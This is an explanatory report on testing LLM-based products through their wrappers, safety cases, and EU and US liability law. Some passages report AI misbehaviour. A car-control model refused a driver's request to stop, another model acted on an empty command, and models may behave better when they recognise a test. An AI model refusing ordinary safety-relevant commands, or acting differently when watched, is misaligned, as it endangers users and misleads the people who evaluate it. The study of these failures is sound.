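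GovTech often treats a refusal as a sign of safety, which is reasonable for a government chatbot but wrong for some other products. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken commands into actions by the car. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The three newer models complied. The researchers used only 30 commands and did not try to estimate how often such failures occur, but this one shows that a refusal that would be harmless in a chatbot can be dangerous in a car.

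The test interface also has to include every wrapper. If the interface returns the health app's answers before the phone trims them, the test will miss the trimming. It is safest to measure the text that appears on the user's screen.

### Tracing a failure to its source

A test of the final output can show that users aren't getting a warning, but not which part of the system lost it. Testers in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot therefore sometimes looked inside the application too. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. One application, at Changi General Hospital, summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. The testing firm Softserve compared its final output with an expert's answer and added two intermediate tests. One checked the facts the model had extracted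 from the reports. The other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. Together, these tests can show whether an error came from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline.

Checking an app's intermediate steps can also reveal faults behind correct answers. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives the example of an app that answers correctly even though its search step retrieved irrelevant documents. The same fault may lead to a wrong answer on the next question.

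Suppose the health app now has a rewriter that makes the model's answers friendlier, followed by a script that shortens them to fit the screen. The deployer asks 300 questions and saves the text at three points. With invented numbers:

| Where the deployer saves the text | Answers that advise seeing a doctor | Lost since the previous point | Gained since the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model output | 288 | – | – |
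| After the rewriter | 282 | 9 | 3 |
| On the user's screen | 222 | 60 | 0 |

Users don't see the advice in 78 answers. The script cut it from 60 and the rewriter dropped it from 9. In the other 9, the model never gave the advice and the rewriter didn't add it. Changing the script would therefore help far more than changing the model. The deployer has to follow each answer through the system to get these counts, because judging by the totals alone, the rewriter would seem to have lost only 6 pieces of advice.

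The raw output here is the model's response to whatever the app sends it, including the deployer's instructions. The deployer can measure the effect of those instructions by asking the model the same questions without them and comparing the responses. IMDA recommends this kind of comparison for any component, and the four-configuration test of harness updates uses the same idea.

In one case from the car study, the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but the speech software passed on an empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. Without seeing the intermediate text, someone might conclude that the model had confused left and right, when it had never received the command. The model still should not have changed lanes on an empty instruction, so both the speech software and the model need attention.

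### What a clean result proves

Suppose the deployer now adopts the separate field for medical advice, and the app inserts a standard sentence about seeing a doctor whenever that field is empty. The field could still contain something useless, such as "no action needed", so the deployer tests again. The test uses 300 new questions, because reusing the old ones would only show that the fix works on the questions that prompted it. This time there are no failures.

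If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An app that failed 1% of the time would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time. The deployer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would have raised that limit to about 1.6%.

A 1% limit on the failure rate may not be good enough, because an app that gives 10,000 answers a day could still fail 100 times a day. The deployer needs about 3,000 clean answers to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but 50 clean answers only show that the failure rate is below about 6%.

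IMDA also repeats the pilot report's mistaken claim that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 63%.

The result holds only for the configuration the deployer tested and for that mix of questions. If 10 of the 300 questions were about chest pain, the test shows only that the failure rate for chest pain is below about 26%. The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question don't count as 300 trials. Similarly, GovTech's 33,600 attack prompts contain far fewer than 33,600 independent ones, because the team made them all from the same 1,600.

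If the person or model checking the answers notices only half of all failures, a test that finds none shows that the true failure rate is below 2%, rather than below 1%. Goh and colleagues recommend testing the checker against human judgements. They warn that "a perfect score does not imply zero risk", and that a poor score need not rule out a launch if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, reduce the danger.

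No single pass mark suits every product. Litmus, the testing service that GovTech built after its pilot, by default requires 95% of answers to be safe, but even one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful medical advice, calls for investigation. IMDA also suggests that an application should be at least as safe as its underlying model. That standard is useful for checking whether a wrapper has undone safety training, but it is too low for a toy whose model was built for adults.

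### Benchmarks that score systems

Some researchers now compare set-ups as well as models. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions, producing 40,800 answers. The models received no outside evidence in one condition, and curated evidence, conflicting evidence or material from document retrieval in others. The condition explained 38% to 45% of the variation on three measures, compared with 8% to 17% for the model's family.

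Scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's experiment. The two studies calculated variation differently, but their results probably also differ because Gringras's scaffolds mostly reorganised the work, while the radiology conditions changed what information the models had. A hospital that compares only models could therefore overlook the choice that matters most. However, the six radiology conditions are laboratory set-ups, not products a hospital could buy.

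Public rankings of finished products hardly exist. IMDA noted in January 2026 that leaderboards still mostly rank models, though it expects rankings of applications if tests become more standardised. Several of the benchmarks it recommends for Singapore and Southeast Asia were still in development at the time. The pilot hasn't filled the gap, because its organisers did not ask for the test results. The pilot continues as a permanent programme, which the OECD dates from July 2025. AI Verify Foundation requires participating testing firms to know how testing an application differs from testing a model.

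### Safety cases

Test results alone don't show that a product is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Car makers, hospitals and others have since taken it up.

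A safety case has three ingredients, which the health app can illustrate:

- **Claim:** fewer than 1% of the app's answers to health questions reach the user without advice to see a doctor.
- **Evidence:** the deployer found no failures in 300 answers.
- **Argument:** the questions resemble those that users ask, the tested version is the one on sale, and the checker would have noticed missing advice.

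Each part of the argument needs its own support. To support the last part, for example, the deployer could delete the advice from 50 answers and count how many deletions the checker catches. The full case would also need claims about every other risk on the app's list, since a user can see the advice and still receive a wrong dose.

Feakins and colleagues criticise one published sketch of a safety case for advanced AI because it leaves out the argument. The sketch lists evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports that claim. They also object to writing the case only after development has finished. An airliner is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests.

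The car study shows that an unfinished safety case can be useful, because a manufacturer could see from it why the system wasn't ready. The researchers tried to argue that neither a slow answer nor a model's failure to do what the driver intended would make Talk2Drive steer too late, and they marked the parts of the argument they could not support. It was unclear, for instance, how a monitor for unsafe behavior would work, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 105 seconds to go from command to action.

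### Parts built for an unknown car

A deployer who uses someone else's model will also want to use the developer's test results. Car makers are in a similar position with parts from suppliers. Their safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, lets a supplier develop a *safety element out of context*, a part designed without knowing which vehicle it will go into. Texas Instruments, for example, documents one of its hardware components as a safety element out of context.

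The supplier must make assumptions about the future vehicle, such as how quickly other parts will respond, and test the part under those assumptions. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier also writes a safety manual on how to integrate, configure and test the part. The vehicle manufacturer then checks whether the assumptions hold for its vehicle. If one doesn't, the supplier's evidence doesn't cover that use, and someone has to change the design or produce new evidence. The supplier's assumptions resemble those in assume-guarantee reasoning.

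A developer's evaluation can enter a deployer's safety case in the same way, with its conditions of use attached. Suppose a developer reports that its model recommends a doctor in 95% of answers to patients. The deployer of the health app would have to check conditions like these:

| Condition behind the 95% | What the deployer finds in the original app |
|---|---|
| The same model version | Holds if the app requests that exact version |
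| Questions in patients' own words | Fails if a template rewrites them as clinical notes |
| No extra instructions | Fails if the deployer asks for a confident tone |
| The user sees the whole answer | Fails, because the script deletes the last sentence |

If even one condition fails, the deployer can't simply copy the 95% into the case. The figure is still a useful starting point, and the failed conditions show the deployer what to test.

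In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare model evaluations to this method, but caution that it is difficult even for cars. One of them advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in several arrangements. Analysing all the possible uses was harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, but the deployer needs evidence for only one, so a developer could help a great deal just by stating exactly how it ran each test.

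Medical software has its own rules for bought-in components, which are known as SOUP (software of unknown provenance). *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) proposes applying these rules to machine-learned models and lists the information that manufacturers would need from whoever trained the model.

The analogy with car parts is limited because engineers expect a component to meet a precise specification. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that language models can't support that kind of guarantee because they work statistically. A developer can promise only how often a model will behave as specified under stated conditions, and the deployer's claims will usually be rates as well.

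### When to test again

A safety case describes one configuration, so any change to the model version, the prompt, the rewriter or the fallback can invalidate it. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after significant changes to the application, and running a smaller selection of them regularly even if nothing has changed. In an international testing exercise described in a document on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, results could depend on the exact model version and on how much its weights had been compressed.

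Some retests can reuse the text saved at the three measuring points. If only the trimming script changes, the deployer can run the new script on the 300 saved texts without calling the model. If the rewriter changes, the deployer can test the new one on the saved raw outputs. A new model version or prompt requires a full repeat, because every later step will receive different text.

A fallback model needs its own test. Suppose the health app switches to a second model when the first is overloaded, which happens for 2% of questions. A random test of 300 questions would include only about six answers from the second model, and even if none of the six failed, its failure rate could still be as high as 39%. The deployer should run a separate test in which the app is forced to use the fallback. Each model also needs its own test in a product like the Kumma bear, whose owner can choose among several.

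*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that testers who use a language model to judge answers also recheck it against human ratings whenever its provider updates it. Otherwise, the safety score might rise only because the judge has become more lenient.

### Cost, hidden parts and models that recognise tests

Testing takes time that small deployers may not have. In the Singapore pilot, many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

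The health app shows that a useful test can be much smaller. Checking 300 answers at three points means reading 900 short texts, which takes seven and a half hours at 30 seconds each. A deployer could also start with the screen and check the earlier points only for answers that failed. Free tools such as Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, automate part of the work, and with a shared service like Litmus, each team doesn't have to write its own questions. Testing a high-risk product still isn't cheap, but if a company can't afford to test a medical app, that is a good reason not to launch it.

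Another objection is that deployers can't inspect everything they rely on. They rarely know how a developer trained a model, and outside testers may know even less. In four of the pilot's projects, testers lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application. Testing the final output still works without this information, though it can't locate the fault. Feakins and colleagues conclude that choosing the right model and monitoring during use matter more when a model can't be inspected.

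Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they would with real users. Realistic questions sent through the ordinary interface make a test harder to recognise, but a capable model may still notice. To check for this, the deployer can take real users' questions, with their consent, and ask them again in the test set-up. If the answers advise seeing a doctor more often in the test than they did originally, the test is too optimistic. This check works for common failures, but it probably won't reveal a model that misbehaves only rarely. Test recognition affects only the parts of the system that contain a model, so the health app's script deletes the last sentence whether or not anyone is testing it.

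### Can a safety case persuade without proving?

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants to launch the product, and a well-written argument can make weak evidence look strong. Safety engineers call the result *paper safety*, a document that only justifies a decision someone has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

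Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development until the product's retirement. They agree that much of the work on AI safety cases so far risks becoming paper safety. Their reply is convincing for a team that looks for hazards early and changes the design in response, but not for one that writes the case just before launch.

One possible safeguard is to have a separate team write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. McDermid and colleagues thought this might have considerable merit for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical, pointing out that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers, so even specialists who work together haven't settled the matter.

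A small deployer could get some of the benefit by giving the safety case to an outsider and asking what is missing. For the health app, a nurse might notice that none of the 300 questions came from the parent of a baby. The deployer would then have to test such questions or stop claiming that the app handles them safely.

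## Who can prevent harm from a wrapper, and who answers for it?

The health app's deployer can fix the app's script in an afternoon. The model's developer can only train the model to resist some instructions, forbid some products by contract, and cut off customers who break the contract.

### What may a deployer change?

OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive in five levels: root, system, developer (here meaning the deployer), user and guideline. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard rule applies that neither users nor deployers can override. If a user asks for a roast, the model should generally provide one, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request.

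Most of the hard rules are prohibitions, so they guard against forbidden content better than they protect required content such as the medical disclaimer, which is only a default. OpenAI considers its defaults helpful in many cases but accepts that they won't suit every user and context. Doctors using a hospital tool, for example, have little need for a reminder to see a doctor.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares a deployer to a fairly trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions an employee follows without asking for reasons. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume there is a sensible reason, such as not wanting to seem to be predicting flight delays. Claude should give an instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could do.

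Some protections hold whatever the deployer writes. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, and should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. A deployer may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. That rule would not have prevented most of the omissions in the test of professional personas, where nobody asked whether they were talking to an AI.

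These protections also apply only to what the model writes. If Claude ends its answer about chest pain with the emergency number, the health app's script still removes it, because the script deletes the last sentence of every answer.

Usage policies go further because they are part of a contract about the product. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It also requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it reaches consumers. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A health app that sends patients unreviewed medical advice might break both policies even before its script deletes anything, but the policies can be enforced only if somebody notices the violation.

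### What can the developer see?

When a model runs on the developer's own service, the developer receives the prepared input, t(x), and produces the raw answer, M(t(x)), but does not receive the text on the user's screen, g(M(t(x))). The health app's raw answers would therefore look fine in the developer's records.

The model's developer could sometimes detect the trimming. A chat app often sends the earlier part of a conversation along with each new message so that the model can follow it. If the health app sends back its trimmed answers, a developer that kept the originals could compare the two and notice that the last sentences are missing. This comparison wouldn't reveal the trimming if the app answers only single questions or sends back the untrimmed originals.

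Problems with a wrapper's audience are easier for the model's developer to spot. A toy maker probably instructs the model to act as a teddy bear talking to a small child, and the developer can search its own traffic for instructions like that. It can also buy the toy and test it, as PIRG did. Both methods cost money, and reading traffic more closely means reading more of people's private conversations.

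If the deployer downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers, the developer sees nothing. If the deployer rents the model through a cloud company, what the developer sees depends on its agreement with that company.

### Does suspending a customer work?

A developer that discovers a harmful product can close the deployer's account. This removes M from the formula but leaves t and g in place, so the deployer can plug another model into the same script.

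FoloToy's bear was back on sale within weeks of OpenAI suspending the company. A suspension can make a product less safe if the replacement model has weaker safety training or the deployer switches to downloaded weights, which nobody can suspend.

Suspension still has some value. It may have contributed to the bear's better results a year later, although publicity and lost sales may have mattered as much. Suspension should work best on deployers who, unlike the maker of a talking toy, need one particular model, for example because only the strongest models can do the job.

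Retailers have more direct control. Amazon can remove a toy from its store regardless of which model the toy uses.

### Models, systems and roles in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. An *AI system* is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or recommendations. According to an explanatory recital in the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

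The Act's names for the parties are confusing. Its "deployer" is an organisation that *uses* an AI system in its work. The company that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is a "provider", and more exactly a "downstream provider". The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lead to these roles for the health app:

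| Party | Role in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The company that trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| The company that sells the health app under its own name | Provider of an AI system |
| A clinic that uses the app with its patients | Deployer |
| A patient who uses the app at home | None, because the use is personal |

So the app company has a provider's duties from the start, even if it never changes the model. The app's purpose determines how demanding those duties are. The strictest rules, such as those on risk management and human oversight, apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and some products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices.

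A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built. This happens if it puts its own name on the system, changes the system substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, such as offering a general chatbot to hospitals for sorting emergency patients. The original provider is then no longer the system's provider, but it has to hand over technical documentation and information about known failures. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

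The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. The main dates in the amended text, with the product liability rules added at the end, are:

| Rule | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Give companies that build on a model information about it | Model provider | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027, for models already on the market by then) |
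| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | System provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Mark AI output in machine-readable form | System provider | August 2, 2026 (December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market by then) |
| Ban on nudification systems | System providers and professional users | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses | Mainly the system provider | December 2, 2027 |
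| High-risk rules for regulated products | Mainly the system provider | August 2, 2028 |
| New product liability rules | Manufacturers, including software companies | December 9, 2026 |

### Does wrapping count as changing the model?

On the European Commission's reading, adding a wrapper does not make someone the provider of a new model. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, with duties of their own, but the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵. A prompt, a template or a script that deletes sentences involves no training, so its total is zero.

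The threshold measures computing, which is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior changes. Even Abliteration, the company that sells a model stripped of its refusals, probably did far too little computing to count as the provider of a new model. The Commission chose a high threshold so that companies could build on existing models without much paperwork. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

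Wrapping can, however, count as changing a *system*. Suppose a hospital supplier buys an approved high-risk system and adds a rewriter that the original assessment did not foresee. If the rewriter affects compliance with the high-risk rules, the supplier becomes the provider, even though the model has not changed.

The Act places few duties on sellers of products that are not high-risk. If the health app offers only general information, almost nothing in the Act would make its seller check whether the medical advice reaches the screen. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and product safety, still apply.

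Model providers must document their models' capabilities and limitations for the companies that build on them. According to the European Commission, this documentation covers intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. The list does not include safety test results or the conditions of those tests, which the health app's deployer would need to reuse the developer's 95%. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models. So a deployer who downloads a smaller open model may get no documentation.

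### Duties to disclose and to mark

Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the AI Office and national authorities had begun enforcing the Act on the same day.

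This duty suits a wrapper well because a fixed line at the top of the screen doesn't depend on the model or its persona, and the app company can confirm it's there by opening the app.

Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as artificial. The mark must be as robust as is technically feasible. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It expects national authorities to rely mainly on the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July.

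The duty to mark AI-generated content falls on the provider of the system. A watermark that Anthropic builds into Claude helps an app company meet this duty, but if the app's own rewriter destroys the watermark, the company still has to mark the text that users receive. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that offers practical steps. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that the code also encourages providers to supply labelling tools. For instance, a shop that makes advertisements with another company's AI should be able to add a visible mark easily.

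An exception covers systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the text they receive or its meaning. This makes sense for a spelling checker. The vendor of a humanizer might also claim the exception by arguing that its tool changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Exempting a product designed to hide machine authorship would be odd, and a regulator could answer that replacing most of the words is a substantial alteration.

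Professional users must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes that one company can be both provider and deployer. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency without controlling how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Hosting services have no duty to keep marks intact, though the guidelines strongly encourage them to do so.

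### A ban aimed at systems

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has also banned *nudification* systems, which produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers in charge, says such apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women".

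The wording, as Osborne Clarke sets it out, covers placing an AI *system* on the market and can be violated in two ways. The first is to market a system whose intended purpose is making such images. An app that wraps a general image model and is advertised as a way to undress people in photos is illegal on this ground, however its maker obtained the model.

The second route covers systems with other purposes, such as a general photo editor. Such a system is illegal if two conditions hold together:

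- Making such images is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent these images reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The safeguards can be anywhere in the system. A model trained to refuse, a filter on its output and a team that acts on complaints would all count. A company can also break the law without changing a model, by wrapping it in software that gets around its refusals.

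Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a blanket refusal of intimate images because a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. The law leaves room for legitimate uses that a rule on the model alone would have to block, because a system can require proof of consent and check it.

The ban on *use* is narrower and applies only to a deployer who uses a system to make such images. The Act exempts personal use, so a private individual who undresses a classmate in a photo does not break this rule, though they may well be committing a crime under national law.

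### Product liability in the EU

Regulators can fine a company, but a fine doesn't compensate a patient who was harmed. In 2024, the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive to replace the one from 1985. It covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product, and its definition of harm includes medically recognised damage to psychological health.

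A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the specific needs of its intended users, which counts against a toy maker whose bear gives answers unsuitable for children.

The maker of a defective *component* is liable as well, if the component made the whole product defective. Components can be intangible, so a model inside an app should qualify. But a component maker escapes liability if the defect comes from the design of the product around it. No court has yet applied these rules to a wrapped model, so the outcomes below are only likely ones:

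| What goes wrong | The company that sells the product | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| A script deletes the model's advice to see a doctor | Liable if the app is unsafe without it | Not liable, because the app's design caused the defect |
| The model states a wrong dose and the app displays it | Liable | Liable too, if the model counts as defective |
| A toy gives a three-year-old an answer suited to adults | Liable | Probably not liable, if the model was sound and the toy maker failed to adapt it |

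If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Suppose the harm comes to €100,000 and the app company is bankrupt. The developer might have to pay everything in the case of the wrong dose, while the patient might get nothing in the case of the deleted advice. The two companies can agree by contract how to split the cost, but the contract can't reduce what they owe the patient.

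It is less certain that bad advice from a chatbot makes a product defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for pain. The column said to leave it on for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice, not in the newspaper as a physical object. A recital in the new directive likewise states that information is not a product.

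An app company could argue that its answers are information too. The argument seems weaker for an app than for a newspaper, since software now counts as a product. It seems weakest for the deleted warning, because the model's advice was sound and a piece of code removed it.

The directive also helps patients prove their claims. A patient who sees only the screen can't know whether the model, the rewriter or the script lost the warning. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the patient has shown to be likely. A deployer that saves the text at each step could use those records to show where the fault lay or that there was none.

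The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds a model released this way into a paid app is still liable for the app, and can't expect the volunteers who made the model to share the cost.

### The American rule on component parts

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under its rule on components, a component's seller is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes harm. If the component is sound, the seller is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

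Without this rule, a supplier of general parts would have to become an expert in every product its customers make. Under the second branch, a supplier is not liable merely for designing a part to a customer's specification or giving technical advice. A developer that only sells access to its model would therefore probably not be liable for the health app's script, but it might be if its engineers had helped design the app and suggested cutting the last sentence.

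The US Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had sold the Navy equipment that needed asbestos parts to work, and the Navy added those parts later. The court held that, under maritime law, a manufacturer must warn of the danger if its product requires the added part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe users will realise this. The health app's case would fail the first condition, because no model requires a script that deletes warnings.

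A court has applied the component rule to a language model at least once. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI sued the app's maker and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also let the claim against Google proceed, on the theory that Google had supplied a component and substantially participated in integrating its model into the app.

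That ruling decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence. Google's position was unusual because the founders of Character.AI had worked on language models at Google. An ordinary model developer whose customers sign up with an e-mail address and a credit card is much less involved in their products.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that another party was at fault, so developers and deployers can still blame each other.

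### California's law on companion chatbots

Another California law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It puts its duties on the *operator*, the party that makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. A companion chatbot is one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt.

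If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. The operator must also have a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users to crisis services, and must publish the details. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

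Several of these duties are easier to meet with a wrapper than with a model. For example, a few lines of code can time a three-hour reminder. Preventing content about self-harm also depends on the model, so an operator that buys its model from someone else has to rely partly on training it did not do.

SB 243 exempts some voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. A robot that tells a child it will feel very sad when the child leaves probably wouldn't qualify. The operator of such a toy would normally be the toy maker, not the model's developer.

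### Should the duties fall on developers or deployers?

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor, argued in 2024 that laws should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. He was opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting among other things that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

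Much of this argument holds for accidental wrapper failures. The deployer knows the audience, can read the script and can test the screen. If developers had to pay for every bad wrapper, deployers would have less reason to test, and developers would have a reason to make their models more cautious for everyone or to stop selling to small companies.

The AI Now Institute and more than 50 experts called for regulation throughout a product's life, not just at the application layer, in a 2023 policy brief, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*. They also argued that developers should not be able to shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Companies that build on a model usually can't inspect its training data, and many will never run a safety test.

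Ng's comparison to a motor is weak here, because the maker of a hastily built chatbot may rely on the model to judge what is safe to tell a child, and nobody relies on a motor for that. A model developer that sells to such customers with almost no checks has some responsibility for what they predictably do. It could at least ask whether a product is for children and, if so, refuse access or require a test.

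A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each party can find out. Developers would answer for faults that appear in the raw output, such as a wrong dose, and deployers for faults that appear only in the finished product. The EU's directive comes fairly close to this with its exemption for component makers. Responsibility can't be divided neatly when a failure needs both parties' choices, as when a model puts its warnings last and a script trims endings, because either choice alone is harmless. The easiest remedy in that case is for the developer to publish where in an answer the model's warnings usually fall, and for the deployer to read that before writing the script.

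None of this helps an injured person if the deployer is a small overseas company with no assets. The EU's directive therefore extends liability to the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU, and in some cases to the online marketplace. Those companies have never seen the model's output or the script, but they can refuse to sell the toy until its maker shows them test results.
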